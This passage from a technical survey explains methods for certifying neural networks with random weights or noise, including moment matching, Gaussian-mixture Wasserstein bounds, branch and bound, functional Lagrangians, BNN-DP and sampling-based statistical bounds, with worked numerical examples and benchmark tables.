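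Kuang and Lin built a small network on which their own method fails. A hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron outputs a large number α if it receives more than 3, and 0 otherwise. The true output is therefore always 0. Moment matching replaces the hidden neuron with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which exceeds 3 in 2.3% of draws. This gives the estimated output a standard deviation of about 0.15α, so increasing α makes the error arbitrarily large.

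The Gaussian approximation can also err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating how often a neuron fires. With a threshold of 1.9 instead of 3, the second neuron fires in half of all draws, but the approximation gives a probability of 18%.

In a network with one hidden layer, moment matching can give a certificate. If the input is fixed and the weights are Gaussian, the weighted sums in the hidden layer are Gaussian, so moment matching gives the exact mean and variance of the output. The same holds for fixed weights and a Gaussian input, a case that *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also works out. By Cantelli's inequality, the output then lies k or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever the shape of its distribution. If the unsafe outputs begin 10 standard deviations above the mean, the failure probability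 is at most 1%. With a second hidden layer, the variance is only approximate, so this argument no longer holds.

Kuang and Lin prove that the error of moment matching shrinks with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, while the error of replacing the activation functions with straight lines generally shrinks only with the second power. When the noise is weak, halving its standard deviation reduces the first error about 16-fold and the second about fourfold. The theorem doesn't supply the missing certificate, because it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and gives a rate instead of the error at a particular noise level. The rate also applies to averages of smooth functions of the output, whereas a failure probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

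### A proven distance to the true distribution

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, approximate the output distribution with a mixture of Gaussians and prove how far the mixture can be from the truth. They measure this with the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two distributions p and q, it is

W₂(p, q) = ( min E[ ‖x − z‖² ] )^(1/2)

where x follows p, z follows q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two. One can picture p as a pile of sand and W₂ as the root-mean-square distance the grains must travel to form the pile q. If p is 0 or 2 with equal probability and q is always 1, every grain travels a distance of 1, so W₂ = 1.

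The method assumes that the weights of different layers are independent. In its basic form it also assumes that they are Gaussian, in which case the weighted sums in the first layer are exactly Gaussian for a fixed input. The algorithm then does the following at each hidden layer:

1. Replace the distribution of the weighted sums with a finite set of points, moving all probability to the nearest point.
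2. Apply the activation function to each point.
3. Combine each point with the random weights of the next layer. For a fixed point this gives an exact Gaussian, so all the points together give a mixture of Gaussians.
4. Merge similar Gaussians to keep the mixture small.

If a weighted sum is standard normal, its best two-point approximation puts probability one half on each of −0.8 and 0.8, and ReLU maps these points to 0 and 0.8. Suppose the next weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the next bias has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Under this approximation, the next weighted sum is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.13.

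Replacing the standard normal distribution with two points gives a W₂ distance of 0.60, and using eight well-placed points reduces it to 0.19. Adams and colleagues have exact formulas for this distance. *discretize_distributions* (2025) is a Python tool that discretizes Gaussian mixtures and returns a certified error bound.

The triangle inequality combines the errors. It states that the distance from p to r is at most the distance from p to q plus the distance from q to r. If e_k is the proven error on entering step k, and d_k and c_k are the new errors from moving probability to points and from merging, then

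e_{k+1} = L_k (e_k + d_k + c_k)

The factor L_k limits how much the activation function and the random weights can stretch a distance. It is the steepest slope of the activation function times the root-mean-square spectral norm of the weight matrix, or an upper bound on that norm. The first error, e_1, is zero.

If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and has a stretch factor of 3, the bound is 0.3 after one hidden layer, 1.2 after two, 3.9 after three and 12 after four. The bound is pessimistic in the same way as a product of spectral norms.

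### How the proven error grows with depth

Adams and colleagues tested networks with one or two random hidden layers, each with 128 neurons and Gaussian weights. The table gives W₂ divided by the typical size of the output (its root-mean-square length), averaged over 100 test inputs. The measured values come from samples, and the proven values come from the recursion.

| Task | One layer, measured | One layer, proven | Two layers, measured | Two layers, proven |
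|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curves | 0.0013 | 0.13 | 0.011 | 2.48 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| MNIST | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0002 | 0.07 | 0.028 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 2.36 |

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the random layers follow a convolutional network with fixed weights. The second random layer multiplied the proven error by 4 to 21, although the measured error never exceeded 5% of the typical output. The paper lists the same two-layer bounds for both 10 and 100 points per Gaussian, so it is unclear which setting produced them.

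Dropout networks are harder to approximate because their outputs form many separate clusters. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the proven error was 0.94 with mixtures of 10 components and 0.36 with 10,000. For a CIFAR-10 network with dropout in its convolutional part, the proven error was about 180.

A bound on W₂ leads to a certificate through a short argument. Pair each true output with an approximate one so that the mean squared distance between them is W₂². By Markov's inequality, the two are more than r apart with probability at most W₂²/r². Therefore

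P(true output is unsafe) ≤ P(approximate output is within r of an unsafe one) + W₂²/r²

The user can choose r freely. A large r makes the second term small but requires the approximate outputs to stay far from the unsafe set. For a classifier, an output can never be farther from the unsafe set than from the point where all scores are zero, because that point is a tie and so counts as unsafe. The right-hand side is therefore never smaller than the square of the relative distance in the table. For MNIST, this lower bound is about 0.3% with one hidden layer and about 20% with two.

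The error guarantee is somewhat better for the averaged prediction. A class probability changes by at most 0.36 times the distance the score vector moves, so the average probability of a class under the mixture is within 0.36 W₂ of the true average.

Adams and colleagues prove that more points and larger mixtures can make the error as small as desired. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of neurons, since even two positions for each of 128 neurons make 2¹²⁸ points. To use fewer points, their algorithm rotates the axes to the directions in which the neurons vary together, divides only the directions with a large variance, and gives each of the others a single position. For two directions with variances 1 and 0.01, two positions in the first and one in the second give an error of √(0.363 + 0.01) = 0.61, almost the same as before. The algorithm typically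 takes tenths of a second per input on a laptop.

All these guarantees cover a finite list of inputs, so they do not cover every slightly altered version of a photograph. The method can handle several inputs jointly, using the same draw of the weights for all of them. This preserves information about how the outputs vary together, which separate output distributions lose.

### Noise sources as extra inputs

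One can move the randomness out of the network instead of approximating the distributions inside it. The output is written as F(x, ξ), where F is a deterministic function and ξ lists all the noise sources. Any method for a fixed network with random inputs then applies to F, provided the method can handle the form of F.

With additive noise, the form is convenient. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x), picks up noise ξ, and sends the result to a second neuron:

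y = ReLU( 2(ReLU(x) + ξ) − 1 )

If both ReLUs are on, y = 2x + 2ξ − 1. If only the second is on, y = 2ξ − 1, and if the second is off, y = 0. So y is piecewise linear in x and ξ together, and this holds for any number of layers. F can even be an ordinary ReLU network, because earlier layers can pass a noise source along unchanged as ReLU(ξ) − ReLU(−ξ).

Independent noise adds one input per neuron, while noise shared by a whole layer adds only one input, which feeds into every neuron of that layer. This approach therefore needs little computation for correlated noise, which the chain formula handles badly.

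Random weights generally do not fit, because the output of a two-layer network contains products such as w₁w₂x. Multiplicative noise has the same problem when it acts on two layers in a row. There are two useful exceptions:

- If the input is fixed and only one layer has random weights, the numbers entering that layer are constants, so its weighted sums are linear in the weights. A layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons has 100,480 weights and biases, but only its 128 weighted sums matter. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, so are the sums, and 128 extra inputs are enough.
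- Dropout multiplies a neuron's output h by a random m that is 0 or 1. If h lies between 0 and a known limit M, the product mh equals ReLU(h − M(1 − m)), which is piecewise linear.

In a certificate about one input, x is fixed and only ξ is random. If x were also random, the certificate would concern the failure probability averaged over inputs. That average could be low even if the network failed every time on a rare input.

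### Tools for fixed networks with random inputs

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) presents the most precise of these tools. It computes the output's cumulative distribution, which is the probability that the output is at most y, for every y. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and is linear on each of them. The method cuts these regions into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and integrates the input's probability density over each one. The result is exact if the density is a piecewise polynomial on a bounded box.

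For example, let y = ReLU(ξ₁ + ξ₂), where both noise sources are uniform between −1 and 1. The output exceeds 1 when (ξ₁, ξ₂) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This triangle has an area of 0.5, and the square of possible noise values has an area of 4, so the output is at most 1 with probability 87.5%.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Kofnov and colleagues construct one ReLU network that is never above the original and another that is never below it. The true output distribution lies between theirs. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but one can cut off its tails and add their probability to the failure bound.

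One of their examples is a flower classifier with two inputs and three layers of 12 ReLU neurons. Independent noise before each of the 36 neurons would add 36 inputs. If that noise were strong enough to turn each neuron on or off regardless of the others, all 2³⁶ on/off patterns would occur, and the algorithm would have to integrate over about 69 billion regions in 36 or more dimensions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, accept a gap between an upper and a lower bound. They divide the input space into boxes, use bound propagation to find boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and add up their probabilities. The idea is the same as with weight boxes, except that Li and colleagues do not draw the boxes at random. They run the network on sample inputs, find which samples land near the boundary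 between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree that places the cuts along that boundary and leaves large boxes elsewhere.

On nine aircraft collision avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons, the gap between the bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, after at most six and a half minutes. On rocket landing controllers with 9 inputs and 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons, it ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from a coarser setting for the rocket, where Li and colleagues stopped dividing boxes at a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.00001 for the aircraft. They acknowledge that high dimensions are still a problem for their method in the worst case. Halving every dimension once gives 512 boxes for 9 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 inputs.

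### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses branch and bound, as ordinary verifiers do, and splits on whether a ReLU is on or off rather than dividing the input space dimension by dimension. In each branch, linear bound propagation encloses the output between two linear functions of the input, and the method computes the probability that the branch occurs and the output is safe.

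In this version of the earlier ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example, x is standard normal and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Before any split, the linear bounds allow a safe probability anywhere between 0 and 100%. After both ReLUs are split, the function is x in one branch and −x in the other. Each branch contributes 43.3 percentage points to the safe probability, so the exact total is 86.6%.

Wang and Tsiotras added weak Gaussian noise to images and asked whether the classification stays correct with a probability of at least 95%. Their largest fully connected networks had 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On these, one version of the method settled 57% of the cases for MNIST (784 inputs) and all of them for CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs) within two minutes per image. Convolutional networks were harder, and on the largest one for CIFAR-10, the better version settled a third of the cases.

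Which method settles more cases depends on the number of inputs. On a benchmark with 5 inputs, an older method that splits the input space settled 92% of the cases and BaB-prob settled 48%. On a benchmark with 3,072 inputs, the older method settled 7% and the better version of BaB-prob settled 57%.

These sizes suggest that BaB-prob could handle additive noise in a few thousand neurons, but Wang and Tsiotras tested only noise on the input. Noise inside the network could be harder, because each neuron near its threshold may need a split. The probability of a branch is an integral over a region with many flat sides, which is slow to compute in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated it by sampling. Although the method can give a proof in theory, the published results are therefore statistical certificates, nearly all with a confidence above 99.99%.

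Without any splits, the integral is easy in any number of dimensions, because a weighted sum of Gaussians is Gaussian. PROVEN, an older method that Wang and Tsiotras used for comparison, relies on this. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent standard normal noise sources, and bound propagation shows that the right class leads by at least

1.5 + 5x − 0.01(ξ₁ + … + ξ₁₀₀₀)

for every x between −0.1 and 0.1 and all noise values between −5 and 5. At the worst x, the lead is at least 1 minus the noise term, which has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise term exceeds 1 with probability 0.08%, and some noise source leaves its range with probability at most 0.06%. So at least 99.86% of draws are safe on the whole set of inputs, which is a proof of probabilistic robustness. A worst-case verifier would have to allow for a noise term of 50.

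Such a good linear bound is hard to obtain because each ReLU that the noise can switch on or off loosens it, and the looseness builds up with depth. On the MNIST networks with 10 layers of 1,024 neurons, PROVEN settled only 7% of the cases.

### Neurons that fire with a certain probability

If every random quantity has finitely many values, the output distribution can be computed without approximation. A program translates each spiking network of Zandian Jazi and colleagues into a Markov chain with finitely many states. A state records the potential of every neuron, which neurons have just fired, and which pulses are still on their way. For each state, the program lists the possible next states and their probabilities.

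Suppose a neuron starts at potential 0 and receives one pulse per time step, and each pulse raises its potential by 1. It fires with probability 0.3 at potential 1 and 0.6 at potential 2. The probability that it stays silent in both of the first two steps is therefore 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A model checker does the same calculation for all states of a network, with no error except rounding in computer arithmetic.

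The number of possible states is a product with one factor per neuron. In a chain of neurons with threshold 100 and connections of weight 80, each neuron contributes a factor of 242, for 121 potentials with and without a pulse. Each connection between neurons contributes a further factor of 2. Most combinations never occur, but the number that do still grows quickly:

| Neurons in the chain | Original weights | Original weights, with rest periods | Rounded weights |
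|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| 3 | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| 4 | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |

The rest periods are the short pauses that real neurons need after firing. The last column shows the effect of CogSpike, a 2026 tool by Zandian Jazi and colleagues that merges states by rounding the weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3. That column has no rest periods, so it should be compared with the second column. They estimate that a model checker with 2 gigabytes of memory can handle chains of up to five or six neurons with the original weights, and of more than ten with rounded weights.

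The number of possible outputs grows the same way in layered networks whose neurons fire at random. A layer of 20 such neurons has about a million possible outputs, which a computer can list, but a layer of 200 has about 10⁶⁰.

Merging also weakens the guarantee. Because rounding can change whether a neuron fires, the model checker's probability for the rounded network is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the original. Finer rounding helps only somewhat. For example, if a neuron has two inputs and weights of up to 100, and its weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 20, rounding must use whole numbers from −10 to 10 to guarantee that the rounded neuron also reaches its threshold in that time step. Ruling out errors for every possible sum would take a range beyond ±200, which is wider than that of the original weights and would save nothing.

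## Can a property be bounded without computing the distribution?

We can bound a property without computing the full output distribution if the property is an average. Most specifications need much less than that distribution. Decision robustness, for example, depends only on the average probability of each class. Backward methods start from the property and work toward the input, computing at each layer the worst possible expected result given the activations that enter it. This produces a function of the input, so one backward pass can cover every input in a set.

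### The exact recursion

Let the number c(y) measure how bad the output y is. If c is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones, its average is the failure probability. For decision robustness, c is the probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the right one, and its average must be negative for each wrong class. For a limit on CVaR, one can fix β and use c = β + max(L − β, 0)/ε. Probabilistic robustness cannot be expressed this way, because it is not a condition on the output distribution.

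For a network with K layers, set λ_K = c and go backward with

λ_k(x) = E[ λ_{k+1}(y) | x ]

where x stands for the activations that enter layer k and y for the random activations that leave it. The value λ_k(x) is the average of c over all runs that pass through x at that point. At the input, λ_0(x) is the exact average for input x, and the specification holds if λ_0 stays below the required limit on all of T.

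Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(w₁x) and outputs w₂h, where w₁ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and w₂ has mean 3. Suppose also that c is the output. Then λ_1(h) = 3h, because only the mean of w₂ matters. For positive x, the average of ReLU(w₁x) is 1.083x, so λ_0(x) = 3.25x. The average output is therefore at most 0.65 for all inputs between 0 and 0.2.

This stops working with a second hidden layer. The average of a ReLU over Gaussian weights has a closed formula, but the next step back requires averaging that formula over the random activations of the previous layer. With 128 neurons, this is a 128-dimensional integral, and computing λ_k takes one for every possible x. Even with a formula for λ_0, one would have to find its maximum over T. This problem includes verifying fixed networks as a special case, which is NP-complete.

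Like the chain formula, the recursion requires independent noise in each layer. If several layers share a noise source, x must include it as an extra entry, which every layer passes along unchanged.

### Any multipliers give a valid bound

*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) argued that worst-case guarantees for probabilistic models are likely to be conservative or vacuous. Berrada and colleagues (2021) proposed a general alternative, the functional Lagrangian. In optimisation, a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for violating a constraint. Here each constraint links the distributions before and after a layer, and its multiplier is a function λ_k of the activations rather than a single number.

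Take any functions λ_1 to λ_K, not necessarily the exact ones, and let x_0, x_1, …, x_K be the activations in one random run. Then

c(x_K) = λ_1(x_1) + Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} [ λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) − λ_k(x_k) ] + [ c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K) ]

because every multiplier appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Now average both sides over all runs. Given x_k, the average of λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) is E[λ_{k+1}(y) | x_k]. An average never exceeds a maximum, so for every input in T

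E[c] ≤ max_{x∈T} E[λ_1(y) | x] + Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} max_{x∈X_k} ( E[λ_{k+1}(y) | x] − λ_k(x) ) + max_{x∈X_K} ( c(x) − λ_K(x) )

where X_k is a box that contains all activations that can enter layer k. This proves the bound for any choice of multipliers. Bad multipliers make it loose but never false. With the exact λ_k, every term except the first is zero, and the first is the true worst-case average.

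The bound replaces one problem about the whole network with a separate maximisation for each layer. Berrada and colleagues choose multipliers of a simple form and improve their parameters by gradient descent. Rough solutions to the maximisations are good enough during this search, but the final evaluation needs exact maxima or upper bounds on them.

With linear multipliers, only the mean weights enter the middle terms, and each maximisation splits into small problems for single neurons. A typical problem is to maximise 3·ReLU(z) − z for z between −1 and 2. The maximum must lie at an end of the range or at zero, and here it is 4, at z = 2. The last layer is harder because c contains the softmax. The algorithm considers separately the cases where each class score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which are easy to check, but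 1,000 classes would give about 10⁴⁷⁷.

### A toy problem

Berrada and colleagues illustrate the bound with a single random step. The input X₀ has mean 0 and variance 1 and lies between −1 and 1, so it must be −1 or 1, each with probability one half. The layer then draws X₁ from a normal distribution with location X₀² = 1 and scale 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1. The task is to find an upper bound on the average of exp(−X₁).

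The true value is exp(−0.5), or about 0.607. Multiplying exp(−x) by a bell curve centred on 1 gives exp(−0.5) times a bell curve centred on 0, and the two bell curves have the same area between 0 and 1.

The range of X₁ alone gives a bound of 1, the largest value of exp(−x). A linear multiplier λ(x) = θx also uses the mean of X₁, which is 0.540 because of the truncation. The bound becomes

max_{0≤x≤1} ( exp(−x) − θx ) + 0.540 θ

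The expression in brackets is convex in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range and equals either 1 or 0.368 − θ. The bound is lowest when these two values are equal, at θ = −0.632, which gives 1 − 0.632 × 0.540 ≈ 0.659. The published figure of 0.37 uses the location parameter 1 in place of the mean and is below the true value, so it is not a valid bound. Adding a quadratic term to the multiplier also uses the mean of X₁² and lowers the bound to about 0.609.

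### Bounded layers and Gaussian weights

The boxes X_k must be finite when the multipliers are linear, because a linear function has no maximum on an unbounded range. Berrada and colleagues therefore assume that each layer turns a bounded box of activations into another bounded box with probability 1. Dropout meets this condition, but Gaussian weights do not. Berrada and colleagues suggest relaxing it to a bound that holds with high probability, and in their experiments they cut off each Gaussian weight at three standard deviations.

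A bound for the truncated weights can extend to the full distribution if the truncation removes little probability. Suppose all weights stay within their limits with probability p, and the average probability of a class over those draws is at most B. The average over all draws is then at most pB + (1 − p). For p = 0.99 and B = 0.3, this bound is 0.307.

At three standard deviations, however, p is tiny. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, point out that truncation keeps only 0.1% of the draws for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons (about 407,000 weights and biases), p is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸. The certificates are still valid for a system that draws its weights from the truncated distribution, for example by redrawing any weight outside the limits.

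### What the functional Lagrangian certified

Berrada and colleagues first tested decision robustness on the MNIST networks from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 study. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images for which they could prove a correct decision, with linear bound propagation alone and with the functional Lagrangian added. The last column gives the accuracy under an actual attack, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

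| Hidden layers | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1x256 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1x512 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2x256 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2x512 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2x1024 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

In five of the six networks, the method closed more than half of the gap between the earlier proof and the attack. It added almost nine minutes per image to the roughly 17 seconds that bound propagation takes alone. But these are the networks whose weights hardly vary, so limits at six standard deviations would have included 99.9% of the draws of the 1x512 network, probably without weakening the result much.

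The boxes X_k also come from bound propagation, and their quality affects the result more than the multipliers do. When Berrada and colleagues computed the boxes with interval instead of linear propagation, the functional Lagrangian certified 57.0% of the images for the 1x512 network. Linear propagation without multipliers certified more, both for this network and for the other five.

The second test was recognising unfamiliar, or foreign, images. A detector flags an image as foreign if its confidence, the highest averaged class probability, is below some threshold. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random foreign one. The certified AUC replaces each foreign image's confidence with a proven upper bound on the confidence that any allowed change could produce. It is therefore a lower bound on the AUC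 under attack.

Berrada and colleagues trained a VGG-style convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and took the foreign images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. For changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, bound propagation gave a certified AUC of 0%, and the functional Lagrangian raised it to 29.5%. An attack reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst-case AUC is between 29.5% and 67.4%. The network has half a million parameters but only one dropout layer, just before the last layer, so most of it is deterministic.

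A certified AUC of 29.5% improves on 0% but does not prove that the network is better than guessing, because a detector that ignores the image and guesses has an AUC of 50%, which no attack can lower. On a small Bayesian network for MNIST, with letters as foreign images, the certified AUC exceeded 50%, at 65.0% for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel and 53.1% for changes of up to 0.03.

The third test used a fixed network and random inputs with an incompletely known distribution. Each pixel of a foreign image receives independent noise within ±0.04, and the noise must satisfy

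E[ exp(tω) ] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t

with σ = 0.1. The certificate has to hold for every noise distribution that meets these conditions. Bound propagation, which uses only the range, gave a certified AUC of 5.4%, and linear multipliers, which also use the mean, gave 5.6%. With an exponential term in the first multiplier, the figure rose to 23.2%.

The exponential term helps because it captures how rarely independent errors add up instead of cancelling. The sum of 784 noise values can reach 31.4, but the condition on exp(tω) implies that it exceeds 10 with probability at most 0.17%. The mean alone doesn't imply this bound. Any zero-mean noise within ±0.04 satisfies the condition with σ = 0.04, so the only assumptions Berrada and colleagues really added to the range were a zero mean and independence between pixels. This σ is smaller than the one they used and might have given a better certificate.

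### What linear multipliers miss

The functional Lagrangian averages over the noise, but with linear multipliers its bound still has to cover the worst case at each activation function. When the earlier sum of 100 standard normal weights, each cut off at ±3, passes through a ReLU, the average output is about 3.9. The best bound a linear multiplier can give is 150, because it has to hold over the whole range from −300 to 300.

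A quadratic multiplier also uses the variance of the sum and gives a bound of about 5. It does not need a finite range in this example, because the square eventually outgrows the ReLU. But quadratic multipliers make each maximisation much harder for wide layers. Berrada and colleagues show that, for fixed ReLU networks, these multipliers lead to a known form of semidefinite programming, in which the unknowns are matrices. Wang and Tsiotras tried a semidefinite method on fixed networks with random inputs, and it ran out of memory on all their MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

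Adams and colleagues tested the functional Lagrangian on a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons that had learned a noisy sine curve. When they limited each weight to within three standard deviations of its mean, the method bounded the mean output only between −7.07 and 9.31. When they tightened the limit to one standard deviation, which discards nearly all draws of the weights, the range was still −1.68 to 0.59.

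### BNN-DP

Adams and colleagues developed BNN-DP to avoid this loss. DP stands for dynamic programming, which means solving a problem in stages from the end. The method follows the exact recursion but replaces each λ_k with two simpler functions, a lower bound and an upper bound. If u is an upper bound on λ_{k+1}, then the average of u(y) given x is at least λ_k(x), so the bounds remain valid from one layer to the next.

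The gain comes from averaging over a layer's weights before bounding anything. For given activations z, each weighted sum in a layer with Gaussian weights is Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on z. If u is linear, we then need only the average of a ReLU over a Gaussian, which the moment-matching formula gives exactly. For the sum of 100 weights, the result is about 4, without truncating the weights.

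This average is a curved function of z, but the next step back needs a linear one. Suppose a weighted sum has mean z − 1 and standard deviation 0.5, for z between 0 and 2. The average after the ReLU rises from 0.004 at z = 0 to 1.004 at z = 2. Because the curve bends upward, the straight line through its ends, about 0.5z + 0.005, bounds it from above, and the tangent at z = 1, about 0.5z − 0.301, bounds it from below. The gap between the lines is 0.31, and using separate lines for z below and above 1 reduces it to 0.06.

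With Gaussian weights, z has no upper limit, and a single line over an unbounded range would be useless. BNN-DP therefore splits each layer's possible activations into a main box, meant to contain nearly all the probability, and the rest. Each region has its own line, which the recursion weights by the probability that the activations fall in that region. The unbounded region's contribution stays finite because a Gaussian's tails shrink much faster than a line grows.

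For a neuron with mean m and standard deviation σ, Adams and colleagues state that a region with no upper limit contributes at most max(m, 0)/2 + σ/√(2π). This is correct if the region starts at or above the mean, but it can fail if the region starts lower. With m = 10, σ = 1 and a region that starts at 0, the true contribution is about 10, but the formula gives 5.4. Regions far out in the tail should meet the condition, but a sound program has to check it.

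Adams and colleagues compared both methods on networks that predict a number. The table shows the width of the proven range for the mean output, averaged over 100 test inputs, so narrower is better. The functional Lagrangian (FL) was run with the network's weights cut off at five standard deviations.

| Hidden layers | Change per input | Noisy sine, BNN-DP | Noisy sine, FL | Robot arm, BNN-DP | Robot arm, FL |
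|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.044 | 0.7 |
| 1x512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 6.4 | 0.041 | 12.6 |
| 2x64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 718 | 0.070 | 31.3 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 0.968 | 9,421 |
| 3x64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 699 | 0.348 | 12,639 |
| 3x256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 |

With one hidden layer, the width of BNN-DP's range hardly depends on the number of neurons, but depth is still a problem. With three layers of 256 neurons, the range for the sine task is 14.2 wide, although a sine curve only runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the activations into more regions would tighten the result, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Adams and colleagues used only two regions per layer in almost all their experiments.

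For a classifier, the certified radius is the largest change per pixel that a method can prove leaves the decision unchanged. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the average certified radius was 0.0131 for BNN-DP and 0.0070 for the functional Lagrangian. With three layers of 64 neurons, the averages were 0.0032 and 0.0014. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels of an 8-bit image differ by 0.0039, so a radius of 0.0032 includes no other 8-bit image.

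The functional Lagrangian did better than BNN-DP on convolutional networks but took over a hundred times longer. On one CIFAR-10 network, it certified a change of 0.00009 with the weights cut off at five standard deviations, and BNN-DP certified 0.00007. The reason may be that BNN-DP's linear bounds are looser for these networks. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the draws that the truncation ignores, but that seems unlikely here. Only the last layer has Gaussian weights, since the convolutional layers use dropout, and all of its weights (at most about 41,000) stay within five standard deviations in more than 97% of draws.

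### Work since BNN-DP

*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested BNN-DP on another MNIST network. The test bounded the average of the strongest wrong class's probability minus the right class's, a difference that always lies between −1 and 1. BNN-DP's range was 1.57 wide, so it ruled out little. The paper's own method, based on random samples, gave a width of 0.1 in a sixth of the time. The comparison favours sampling because that method's bound concerns an average over randomly drawn inputs as well as weights, while BNN-DP's holds for the worst input in T.

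There is no obvious successor that proves tighter bounds on the same average. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) uses samples to bound the averaged prediction for one input at a time, at a stated confidence.

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, prove a bound on error without computing the average error. They study variational autoencoders, in which one network (the encoder) turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, and a second, fixed network (the decoder) turns a random draw from that distribution back into an image. Their method finds a box that, for every input in T, contains the draw with probability at least 1 − δ. It then uses ordinary bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the decoder's error over the whole box. For each input in T, the error therefore exceeds this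 limit with probability at most δ.

They use the bound during training, so that both networks learn to keep it small. In their experiments on images and wireless signals, this greatly reduced the worst-case error with little loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The approach suits these models because all their randomness is in one short list of numbers. With 32 independent numbers and δ = 5%, the box extends about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the encoder's means. For a network with 100,000 random weights, the method would need a single wide box covering all the weights, and the limits would be very loose unless the weights hardly varied.

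## Why not simply run the network many times?

Running the network many times is usually the best method for a single input and a failure rate that is not tiny. It needs only the outputs, so it works for any architecture and any source of noise. The number of runs does not depend on the number of weights, whereas many methods that compute with distributions fail when there are too many weights. The certificate is statistical, but the user can choose the confidence level. The method runs into difficulty when failures are very rare, when the certificate must cover a set of inputs, or when the noise stays fixed for the life of a chip.

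### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a network fails with unknown probability p at some input, and k of N independent runs fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share can be from p:

P( |k/N − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating p to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes N = ln(2000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 38,000 runs. The inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it also covers averaged class probabilities. After 1,000 runs, the observed average is within 0.062 of the true one at the same confidence. If the observed average for the right class is 0.57, the true average is above 0.5 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies the averaged decision at that input.

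For small p, Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful. It would take about 3.5 trillion runs to show that p is below one in a million, even if none of them failed. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. Its upper limit p_U solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^{N−i} = δ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If the failure rate were p_U, we would see k or fewer failures with probability only δ. With no failures the left side is (1 − p_U)^N, which gives p_U = 1 − δ^{1/N}.

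| Statement, at 99.9% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| p is within 0.01 of the observed share | 38,005 |
| p is below 1%, after no failures | 688 |
| p is below 0.1%, after no failures | 6,905 |
| p is below one in a million, after no failures | 6.9 million |
| p is below one in a million, after one failure | 9.2 million |

Running the network 6.9 million times takes less than 12 minutes at 10,000 runs per second, but 80 days at one run per second. A good network can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, ten times better than required, it still has a 50% chance of failing at least once in 6.9 million runs.

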